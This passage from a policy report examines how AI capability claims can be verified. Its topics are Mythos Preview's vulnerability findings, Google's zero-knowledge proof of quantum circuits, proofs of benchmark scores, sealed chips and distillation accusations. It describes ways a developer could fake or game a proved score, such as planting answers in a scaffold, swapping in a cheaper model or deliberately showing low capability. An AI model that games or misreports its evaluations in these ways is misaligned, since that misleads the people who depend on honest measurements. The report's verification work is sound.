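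Patches are better evidence because maintainers don't work for Anthropic and have little reason to fix an imaginary flaw. The 629 patches show that Claude models can find real flaws in large numbers, but they don't establish the original claim of thousands of *high-severity* flaws. The best evidence for that claim is in a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for 1,094 (62.4%). Anthropic applied this rate to all 6,202 such findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 were high or critical. That seems plausible, but about 2,800 of the 3,900 were extrapolated.

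### What the sceptics got right

Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained in April that Anthropic had announced a powerful model but "you can't evaluate it yourself". The most persistent critic since then has been Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Soon after the launch, VulnCheck searched the public CVE database, the standard register of software flaws, and found only 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers.

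By November the number had grown to 442, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck was still unimpressed, noting that these were about 0.5% of the year's CVEs, that attackers had exploited only two of them, and that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

The figure of 15 fixes is misleading because VulnCheck counted only ledger entries marked "fixed", which rose from 202 to 217. Anthropic's broader count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that this count includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck also described all 7,349 ledger entries as public, although most show little more than a hash and some severity ratings.

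VulnCheck's other complaint was that 1,654 findings were duplicates, which made it doubt the 94.2% confirmation rate. Anthropic counts a duplicate as valid if the flaw is real, even if somebody else reported it first. That is reasonable for a claim about capability, since a model that independently finds a known flaw has still found a flaw. Duplicates do make the project less useful to maintainers, who have to read the extra reports. The low number of exploited flaws is also weak evidence against the model, because the project's purpose was to fix flaws before attackers could use them.

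VulnCheck has a better case on severity. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert reviewers agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and the maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own software, but a 40-point gap is hard to explain that way, especially since by May Anthropic's own reviewers had also downgraded many findings.

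Garrity had also complained in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that in June ten findings were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline, and that the ledger omitted the one CVE named in the April announcement. That CVE now appears on Anthropic's list. The delays are a more serious problem, because outsiders can't check a finding until Anthropic reveals it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, which should shorten the wait.

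### Was Mythos Preview a leap?

Finding thousands of real flaws doesn't show that a model is much better than its predecessors, which might have found the same flaws if anyone had paid to run them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore considered the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of the flaws.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend on exploits, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*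 also found "a step up over previous frontier models".

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious CVEs in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so people were searching much harder. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This would be a controlled comparison only if Mozilla had spent about the same effort both times.

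The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview produced five reports on curl, one of which identified a real, low-severity vulnerability. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. The later severity figures cast some doubt on the second advantage.

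### Google's secret quantum circuits

A hash commitment is useful when the developer expects to reveal the finding within months. In March 2026, Google Quantum AI had a discovery that it didn't want to reveal at all. Human researchers made that discovery, but a laboratory whose AI finds a weakness in encryption faces the same choice, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026.

The discovery concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrency wallets and much web traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break it. Nobody has built one, so defenders want to know how large it would have to be. They measure this in logical qubits, which are the machine's error-corrected units of memory, and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues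 (2026) announced two quantum circuits for breaking a key. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 and 70 million. They estimated that a machine with under 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit in minutes. Earlier estimates of the physical qubits needed were nearly 20 times as large.

Researchers had usually published such circuits in full. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) argued that doing so would now give attackers a roadmap. Saying nothing would also be dangerous, because defenders who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off switching to safer encryption. An estimate without evidence could also damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. Google therefore consulted the US government and published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits.

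### What the proof established

Google's team wrote a public program that takes a circuit as input. The program publishes the circuit's hash, generates 9,024 test problems, simulates the circuit on each one, and counts its gates and qubits. It stops with an error if any answer is wrong or the circuit exceeds the stated limits. The team ran the program on the secret circuit inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system that produces a short proof that a program ran successfully. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

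The program derives the test problems from the circuit itself, so Google couldn't choose easy ones. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

0.99^9024 ≈ 2^−130.

With only 500 tests, a bad circuit would have about a 0.7% chance of passing. Google could then have kept making trivial changes to the circuit, each of which would generate new test problems, until a version passed after about 150 attempts. With 9,024 tests, no realistic number of attempts would be enough.

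The proof covers only point addition, the most expensive step of the attack. For the design with fewer qubits, it shows that Google had a circuit for this step with at most 2.7 million of the expensive gates and 1,175 qubits. The full attack repeats the step 28 times, with a small extra cost each time:

(2.7 million + 3 × 2^16) × 28 ≈ 81 million gates.

This is within the announced 90 million, but readers have to use a formula from published research to extrapolate from the step to the full attack. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* warns that the proof wouldn't catch an error elsewhere in the attack. The proof also doesn't cover the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, which assumes that engineers can keep error rates low in a far larger machine than any they have built.

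The 1% error allowance matters less. As a rough guide, if each of the 28 steps independently had a 1% chance of failing, the attack would still succeed about 75% of the time, and the attacker could run it again if it failed.

Symbolic Software, which advises clients on cryptography, called the result a strong signal but not conclusive evidence. It still told its clients to design new systems with encryption that resists quantum computers, because preparing too late would be much worse than preparing too early.

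### A false proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a false proof that Google's original verification code accepted. The proof was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which would have beaten both of Google's circuits. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company made the proof by exploiting bugs in Google's program, not through a quantum breakthrough. Google has since fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits says they don't affect Google's scientific claims.

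A claim of zero gates would have made any expert suspicious. Someone trying to deceive experts could have claimed a believable number, such as 10% fewer than Google's. The cryptography worked as intended, but it proved only that the program had accepted the circuit, and the program could be wrong.

Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. Several independently written checkers had to accept the Riemann proof, whereas Google's claim depended on one program. But Google had published that program with good documentation, which is how Trail of Bits found the bugs. If a laboratory had kept its checking program secret, readers would have had to trust it much more.

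### The secret lasted two months

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, posted *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which gave circuits of similar size in full. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement and co-written its paper, congratulated him the same day. Gidney recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that Google had published a key idea four months before the proof, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher had read Google's earlier papers and worked out the rest.

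This was better evidence for Google's claim than the proof had been, because experts could now study a circuit of the claimed size and look for mistakes. It also showed how little the secrecy had achieved. Gidney had agreed to the zero-knowledge proof, partly because it seemed fun, but now thinks researchers should publish openly, for three reasons:

- Announcing a secret solution attracts attention to the problem. Gidney thinks publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem in such a small field by a hundred.
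- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. The mathematician George Dantzig famously solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework.
- A proof tells criminals and hostile governments who has the secret, and therefore whom to threaten.

Later work fits the prediction about attention. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to shrink circuits for this step. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited a public design for the full attack with 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates, about a third of Google's figures. Some of this progress would probably have happened anyway, since the resources needed for quantum attacks had been falling for years.

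Google's argument for secrecy is stronger for software flaws than for quantum circuits. An attacker could use a browser flaw today, and a patch may take only weeks, so even a short delay in publishing the details protects people. Nobody can yet run the quantum circuits, and replacing the encryption will take years (Google's target is 2029), so a two-month delay gave defenders little protection.

Gidney's worry about threats also matters more for discoveries that can already be used. If an AI laboratory proved that it alone could break an encryption system in daily use, intelligence agencies would know to target that laboratory by hacking its computers or bribing its employees.

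## Proving a benchmark score without revealing the model

Google's zero-knowledge proof hid a quantum circuit, but a proof could equally hide an AI model. A developer could prove that its model scored 82% on a test without revealing the weights, and a rival could check the proof without buying access or trusting a certifier. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this "verifiable testing", which means proving that a reported score came from the declared questions and a committed model, under a specified procedure.

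The proof must be sound, which means a developer has almost no chance of producing a passing proof of a false claim. It must also be zero-knowledge, which means the people who check it learn only that the claim is true.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2, both secret. A question is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the model answers "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least 10. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a hash of the weights and a random string.

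The developer then writes the model's arithmetic as a circuit, which here just means a list of elementary steps:

1. a = w₁ × x₁
2. b = w₂ × x₂
3. s = a + b
4. Answer "yes" if s ≥ 10, and "no" otherwise.

For the question (2, 3), a and b are both 6, s is 12 and the answer is "yes". The question, the answer and the commitment are public, while the weights and the values of a, b and s stay secret. The developer has to prove that it knows weights that match the commitment, and values of a, b and s that satisfy every step.

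Checking the steps of a real model one by one would take at least as long as running it. Proof systems therefore mix many steps together using a random number, r. For the first three steps, the check is

(a − w₁x₁) + r(b − w₂x₂) + r²(s − a − b) = 0.

If the steps are right, every bracket is zero, so the total is zero for any r. If the developer cheats by writing a = 7 and leaving s at 12, the total is 1 − r², which is zero only if r is 1 or −1. If r can take two billion values, this cheat has a one in a billion chance of passing. The last step needs a different method, such as proving that s − 10 appears in a public table of non-negative numbers.

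The developer must commit to a, b and s before it learns r, or it could choose errors that cancel out. In practice it computes r by hashing its own commitments, much as Google derived its test problems from the secret circuit. Real systems combine many such checks. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system in which a false proof has an overall chance of about 2^−103 of passing. To make the proof zero-knowledge as well, the developer hides the values with random numbers, so the checker can test the equation without seeing a, b or s.

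### From single answers to a score

A benchmark has many questions, so the developer has to combine many proofs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to do this. The simplest is to publish all the proofs with the model's answers and let readers work out the score. This adds little computation and lets readers look for other patterns, such as worse results for some groups of people. However, a rival could use the published answers to train a copycat model.

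Alternatively, the developer can make one more proof, which checks all the others and reveals only the score. The circuit then has to mark the answers too. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, which need one comparison each, but much harder for a programming test such as HumanEval, because the circuit has to run the programs the model wrote.

Hiding the answers can matter even though the proofs reveal nothing. If the two-weight model output s instead of "yes" or "no", its answers to (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be 3 and 2, which are the secret weights. A real model has far too many weights for anyone to read them off this way, but its answers still reveal some of what it can do.

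### Why the weights have to come first

A valid proof shows that the committed model got the score. It doesn't show that the score means anything, because a developer who already has the questions can build a model around them. A table listing the answers to 500 known questions would score 100%, and the proof of that score would be perfectly genuine. The order of events therefore matters:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
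2. Somebody else writes the questions, or draws them at random from a large pool.
3. The developer runs the model on the questions and makes the proofs.
4. Anyone who wants to checks them.

A developer could still commit to many versions of a model and publish a proof only for the best one, so outsiders should count the commitments it made before the draw.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a developer could run the test many times and prove only the highest-scoring run. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the customer supplies, which limits the developer to one run per question.

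### The first proofs

South and colleagues tried their method on models of several kinds in 2024, using a toolkit called ezkl that converts a model into a circuit:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Time to check it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 kB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 kB |
| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 kB |
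| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.07 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB |
| nanoGPT (a small language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB |

The nanoGPT proof took about 20 times as long as the image generator's, although nanoGPT has a quarter as many weights. Proving time depends on the number of steps in the circuit, and nanoGPT's circuit had nearly five times as many. The proof also needed a 219-gigabyte proving key, a file the developer has to keep in memory. South and colleagues found that this memory requirement was the main limit on model size.

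One output of a language model is one token, so proving nanoGPT's output took 46 minutes per token. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take 64 days, though the developer could prove the tokens in parallel on different machines. Checking the proofs takes under three seconds per token.

Other users of ezkl had problems with memory too. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that ezkl ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine once a model's layers were more than 512 numbers wide. *NanoZK* proves each layer separately instead of building one huge circuit, and each proof stays below 4 kilobytes however wide the layer is.

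zkLLM, also from 2024, handled models of up to 13 billion weights, about 50,000 times as many as nanoGPT. Its methods suit the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran zkLLM on Llama-2-7B. Making a proof took 388 seconds, checking it took 2.4 seconds, and the proof was 183 kilobytes.

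Later papers disagree about how much text a zkLLM proof covers. *DiFR* (2025) treats 803 seconds as the time for one token with the 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. Solberg calculates that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per weight and token, which is about right if the 803 seconds covered some 2,000 tokens. If they covered only one, the ratio would be nearly 90,000. Solberg's reading is more plausible, because a model of this type can process all the tokens of an existing answer in a single pass.

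On that reading, a 2,000-token answer takes roughly 15 minutes, and a 500-question test takes

500 × 15 minutes = 125 hours.

Proving the score would take five days of computing, for a test that the model might finish in about an hour. A developer with a major announcement could wait five days, or split the questions among 125 machines and finish in an hour. But these figures are for a model with 13 billion weights, which was already small in 2024.

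### Faster systems in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, proving inference was still discouragingly slow. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint from that year in which proving Llama-3 8B's inference took 150 seconds per token on a single processor core, or 83 hours for a 2,000-token answer. Another system, zkGPT, proved inference for the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

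Things changed in the second half of 2026. In August a start-up called Attestable announced early results for a 31-billion-weight model. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, and Solberg's company MoonMath released Sable. The 500-question test comes to a million tokens, which each system would take this long to prove on one GPU:

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Time for a million tokens | Hides the weights? |
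|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | about 2 | 125 hours | Yes |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 5.2 hours | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 65, with four texts at a time | 4.3 hours | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 111, with 24 texts at a time | 2.5 hours | Yes |

FlashProve can handle such a large model because Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The proving work depends mostly on the weights in use. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the developer spends about 39 minutes making the commitment, which covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is 18.8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

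Sable's proofs are bigger, at 135 megabytes for a 4,096-token text. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents per text of that length, so proving the score on the million-token test would cost about $16. Computing cost is no longer a good reason to leave a score on a test of this size unproved.

The systems prove slightly different things, however. FlashProve can't yet handle the 2,000-token answers in the example, because it allows at most 1,024 tokens per request. By default, each proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a given text, which is enough for a multiple-choice question. An optional mode covers every token of a longer reply but applies a looser test to each. This mode also accepts truncated replies, so a developer could cut a reply off just before the model switched to a different answer.

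Sable covers the whole reply, including the point where it ends, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Its proofs reveal some information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. MoonMath therefore offers it for open-weight models, where there is nothing to hide, and for auditors. (Solberg's comparison of the two systems comes from a competitor, but it is fair about this weakness.)

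Checkers can also save work by accepting less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the developer commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, then reveals only the values and weights along a path through the network. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM's proof. Substituting a different model would change nearly every value, so checking one path would probably detect it, but a small change off that path could go unnoticed. Each check also reveals a few of the weights.

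### Frontier models and long agent runs

Developers don't publish the size of their frontier models, so any estimate of proving time for them is a guess. If a model uses 300 billion weights per token and proving time grows in proportion, the million-token test would take about 120 days at zkLLM's speed but 44 hours at FlashProve's.

Agents' scores are much harder to prove because agents read and write much more text. The example of a testable claim earlier in this report allowed Model A two million tokens for each of 50 software flaws, or 100 million in total. At FlashProve's speed, proving that many tokens for the 300-billion-weight model would take about 4,400 chip-hours, or less than two days on 100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the proof would cost under $9,000.

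That estimate is too low if the texts are long. A language model compares each token with all the earlier ones in a step called attention, and doubling the length of a text quadruples the work in that step. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens, but 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384, the same total number of tokens. Attention was about half the work at the longer length. If the pattern continued, one text of two million tokens would take about 34 days, even for a 32-billion-weight model. The GPU also wouldn't have enough memory, since the 16,384-token proof already used 72 of its 96 gigabytes.

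An agent that wrote a summary and started afresh every 16,384 tokens would avoid most of this, and Sable could prove its two million tokens in about 13 hours. The developer would have to build the agent that way before the test, and the agent might do worse than one that could see its full history.

A simpler way to get a rough estimate of a proof's cost is to multiply the cost of the test by the ratio of proving time to ordinary computing time. Solberg measured this ratio at 41 to 50, and Pogorelec (2026) gives 70 to 95 for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. ARC Prize's $26,000 run of GPT-6 Astra would therefore cost about $1 million to $2.5 million to prove, or less if the $26,000 included a profit for OpenAI. A leading laboratory could afford that for an important claim but wouldn't do it for every test.

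### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof doesn't rule out that the benchmark questions were in the model's training data. The evaluator can rule this out by writing the questions after the developer has committed to the model. But the developer sees the questions when running the model to make the proofs, so the evaluator can't safely use them again.

In principle, a developer could also prove what it trained the model on. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes about 131 seconds to prove the part of the calculation it covers for a 512-token challenge to a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, one machine would take about 120,000 years to prove every token of a training run as long as DeepSeek-V3's, which used 14.8 trillion tokens. Proofs of training therefore have to rely on samples, which could easily miss 500 test questions in the training data.

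Another gap is the scaffold, because the proof covers only what the model wrote in response to its input, and part of that input may come from a web search or a program the model ran. A dishonest developer could put the answer in a fake search result, and the proof would still be valid. To rule this out, the developer could publish every tool's output, which would expose the whole run, or prove the tools' work too. Bugs can also let false proofs through, as they did with Google's program. FlashProve's protocol was proved correct in Lean, but the software that implements it was only tested.

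The proved score also belongs to a slightly different model. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the last digits can depend on the chip and on which other requests it is handling. A proof needs arithmetic that gives the same result every time, so these systems convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

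The loss in quality is smaller than these differences suggest, because many of the substituted words are as good as the originals. On two Qwen3 models, Sable's conversion lowered scores on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test by at most 1.7 points. That hardly matters for a claim that a model *can* do something, since a proved score of 80% still shows what the converted model can do. A developer could also serve the converted model to customers. Solberg found that it ran as fast as a common 8-bit version for one user at a time, and at 79% of that version's speed for 32 users at once.

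Using more precise numbers would narrow the gap but make the proofs slower. According to *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the length of the text affects proving time much more than the precision of the weights does. But making other numbers more precise can slow proving substantially. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits instead of 8 in part of the attention step would recover about a third of Qwen2.5-32B's lost accuracy and add 30% to 68% to the proving time.

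*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the conversion by checking a random share of the ordinary calculation and allowing each operation a small, specified rounding error. In nearly four million checks across five models, the system never rejected an honestly computed result. A cheat could use this allowance to alter the calculation slightly, but probably not enough to pass off one model as another.

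Customers also want to know whether the model that earned the score is the one they are using. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives this as a main reason for building FlashProve. A provider can attach a proof to an answer, and the customer can check the proof against the commitment from the benchmark. To reduce computation, South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer immediately and prove an answer only when a customer challenges it. If a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of requests, 44 random challenges have a 99% chance of catching it. Statistical tests of model identity often missed substitution at that rate even with 200 requests.

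A proof of a benchmark score provides little evidence that a model *cannot* do something, because a developer who wants a low score can commit to a weaker model or prompt the model badly and still produce a valid proof.

### Running the test inside a sealed chip

A trusted execution environment offers much of what a zero-knowledge proof does, with a small fraction of the computation. The chip keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read them. At the factory, the chipmaker gives each chip a secret signing key and publishes a certificate for it. When the chip loads a program, it computes the program's hash and signs it, producing a statement called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and compare the hash with that of the program they expected.

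*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to benchmarks, and describes a prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1. An audit of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test program and publish its code.
2. The chip loads the program and signs its hash.
3. Both sides check the attestation. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
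4. The program runs the test inside the sealed environment.
5. The chip releases the score with a signed statement of which program, weights and questions produced it.

Neither side sees the other's secret, so the evaluator can reuse the questions on the next model, an advantage over a zero-knowledge proof made on the developer's own machines. The test program can include a scaffold and tools, provided they don't need the internet, and the model can use its normal arithmetic. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this kind of arrangement in a pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, using a public model in place of a secret one.

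Peng and colleagues rate the slowdown as low for sealed hardware and moderate to high for zero-knowledge proofs. If a sealed chip ran 10% slower, a two-hour test would take 12 minutes longer. If a zero-knowledge proof multiplied the computing time by 50, the same test would take more than four days on the same hardware. Sealed hardware is therefore the more practical choice for long agent runs.

The attestation is also easier to misread. It identifies the program but doesn't show that the program works properly, so somebody still has to read the code and make sure that it marks answers fairly and can't leak the questions. It also doesn't show how the developer trained the model. The developer should publish a commitment to the weights before the test, for the same reason as in a zero-knowledge proof.

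The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the chipmaker. A company that holds the signing keys, or a thief who steals them, could sign a statement for a test that never happened. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, and a sceptic can check it with software written from scratch.

In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protection that sealed chips provide. A bank that rents these chips from a cloud company may accept that risk, because the cloud company has little reason to attack its own customers. In a capability test, however, the developer may own the chips and also be the party under suspicion. Running the test in a neutral data centre with guards and cameras would be safer, though the developer would then worry about somebody extracting the weights.

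### Would a rival state trust the chips?

If an American laboratory offered China an attestation from an Nvidia chip, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe it. Nvidia is an American company, and they would assume the US government could obtain its keys or order it to build in a secret weakness. American officials would distrust a Chinese chip for the same reason. An attestation can help convince a customer or an allied regulator, but between rival states it mostly replaces trust in the developer with trust in the developer's government.

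One possible solution is to run the same test on two chips, one from each country, and accept the score only if the results match. Faking a score would then require both chipmakers to cheat in the same way. The test would have to use whole-number arithmetic like Sable's, since ordinary rounding could produce different results even on chips that haven't been tampered with.

The developer would have to load its weights onto the rival's chip. A hidden weakness in that chip couldn't fake the result on its own, but it could let the rival copy the weights, which are worth far more to the rival than the score. Few governments would let a leading laboratory take that risk. Both sides might accept a third country's chips, but very few countries can make chips that are fast enough. With a zero-knowledge proof, the weights never leave the developer's machines, and the rival checks the proof on its own.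 States that distrust each other's hardware therefore have good reason to accept the 50- to 100-fold overhead for their most important claims.

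## What each kind of evidence gives away to rivals

A laboratory that wants to sell an invention has to show it to the buyer, and a buyer who has seen it may no longer need to pay. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow called this a "fundamental paradox" of the market for information. If the laboratory shows nothing, the buyer may judge the invention by the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose one training method in ten is worth 100 and the rest are worthless. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most 10 for any of them, so the owner of the good one won't sell. Arrow argued that patents only partly help, because using information reveals some of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

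A developer making a capability claim is better off than Arrow's seller because it has to show only what its system does and can often keep the method secret. But nearly all evidence gives something away to rivals. They may learn that a feat is possible, how the model behaves, some facts about its internals, or how the developer built it. These losses make up most of the disclosure cost that keeps laboratories silent in Verrecchia's model.

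### Learning that something is possible

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and released a preview version. On 20 November DeepSeek (2024) launched a preview of R1 and claimed "o1-preview-level performance" on two sets of mathematics problems. The full R1 followed on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 74.4% OpenAI had reported for o1.

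OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave rivals a lot of information. OpenAI said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought, and published charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with more training and more thinking time. It also published the model's reasoning on several hard problems. It left out the training algorithm, the reward rules and the data. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the full version.

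The original version of *DeepSeek-R1* credits o1 as the first model to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, but says how to do this well was still an open question. Other researchers had tried reinforcement learning, search algorithms and rewarding individual steps, but none had matched o1. DeepSeek had to discover for itself that simple rewards for correct answers in the right format were enough. Its researchers had published its training algorithm, GRPO, months before OpenAI announced o1, so the algorithm can't have come from o1. The 130 days therefore measure how fast a well-prepared laboratory caught up, and one starting from nothing would have needed longer.

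Merely knowing that something works can change what a rival does. Suppose a research project costs $1 million and returns $5 million if it succeeds. A laboratory that gives it a 10% chance expects to get back $500,000 and doesn't start. If a competitor's success raises that estimate to 60%, the expected return is $3 million and the project goes ahead, even though the competitor has revealed no technical details. Any evidence that convinces a rival has this effect, even a zero-knowledge proof, because a rival that believes a developer has done something also believes it can be done.

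### Copying a model from its answers

Training on a model's answers can transfer much of its ability to another model, as DeepSeek showed. It fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on the AIME problems, and this distillation worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly to the smaller model. DeepSeek invited others to do the same with R1, but a customer can also collect answers for this purpose from a company that forbids the practice.

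In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thinks it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
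| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents' coding and tool use |

The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging about 700 exchanges each, which isn't suspicious for a single customer. Anthropic says it identified them because coordinated accounts sent near-identical prompts tens of thousands of times. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, so hiding the raw chain of thought gives only partial protection. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

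Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and data attached to the requests. Some of this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic published totals but not the logs, so outsiders have to trust its attribution. It also used the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

Anthropic's countermeasures include detection software, sharing information with other laboratories, and stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. Honest testers might also use these accounts.

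Other American companies have made similar accusations. In a memo on 12 February, OpenAI told a congressional committee about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (Reuters, in The News). Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for evading its defences. In September OpenAI accused Moonshot as well (Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Mahmood's testimony to Congress lists Google and xAI among the other accusers.

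The White House had made the same accusation earlier in the year, and on 8 September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of those companies' strategy. By October Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

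The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) calls the US distillation accusations baseless and says that many American companies distil Chinese models. In September the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Neither reply addresses the specific accounts and requests. The Next Web, in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, knew of no accused company that had publicly rebutted the agencies' details.

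DeepSeek has answered an older and narrower charge, that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The company denied this to the referees when *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* concedes that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but says DeepSeek didn't deliberately add any in the final phase of pretraining. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be 100% sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the training method worked without copied examples. DeepSeek's defence doesn't cover Claude, or anything the company has done since.

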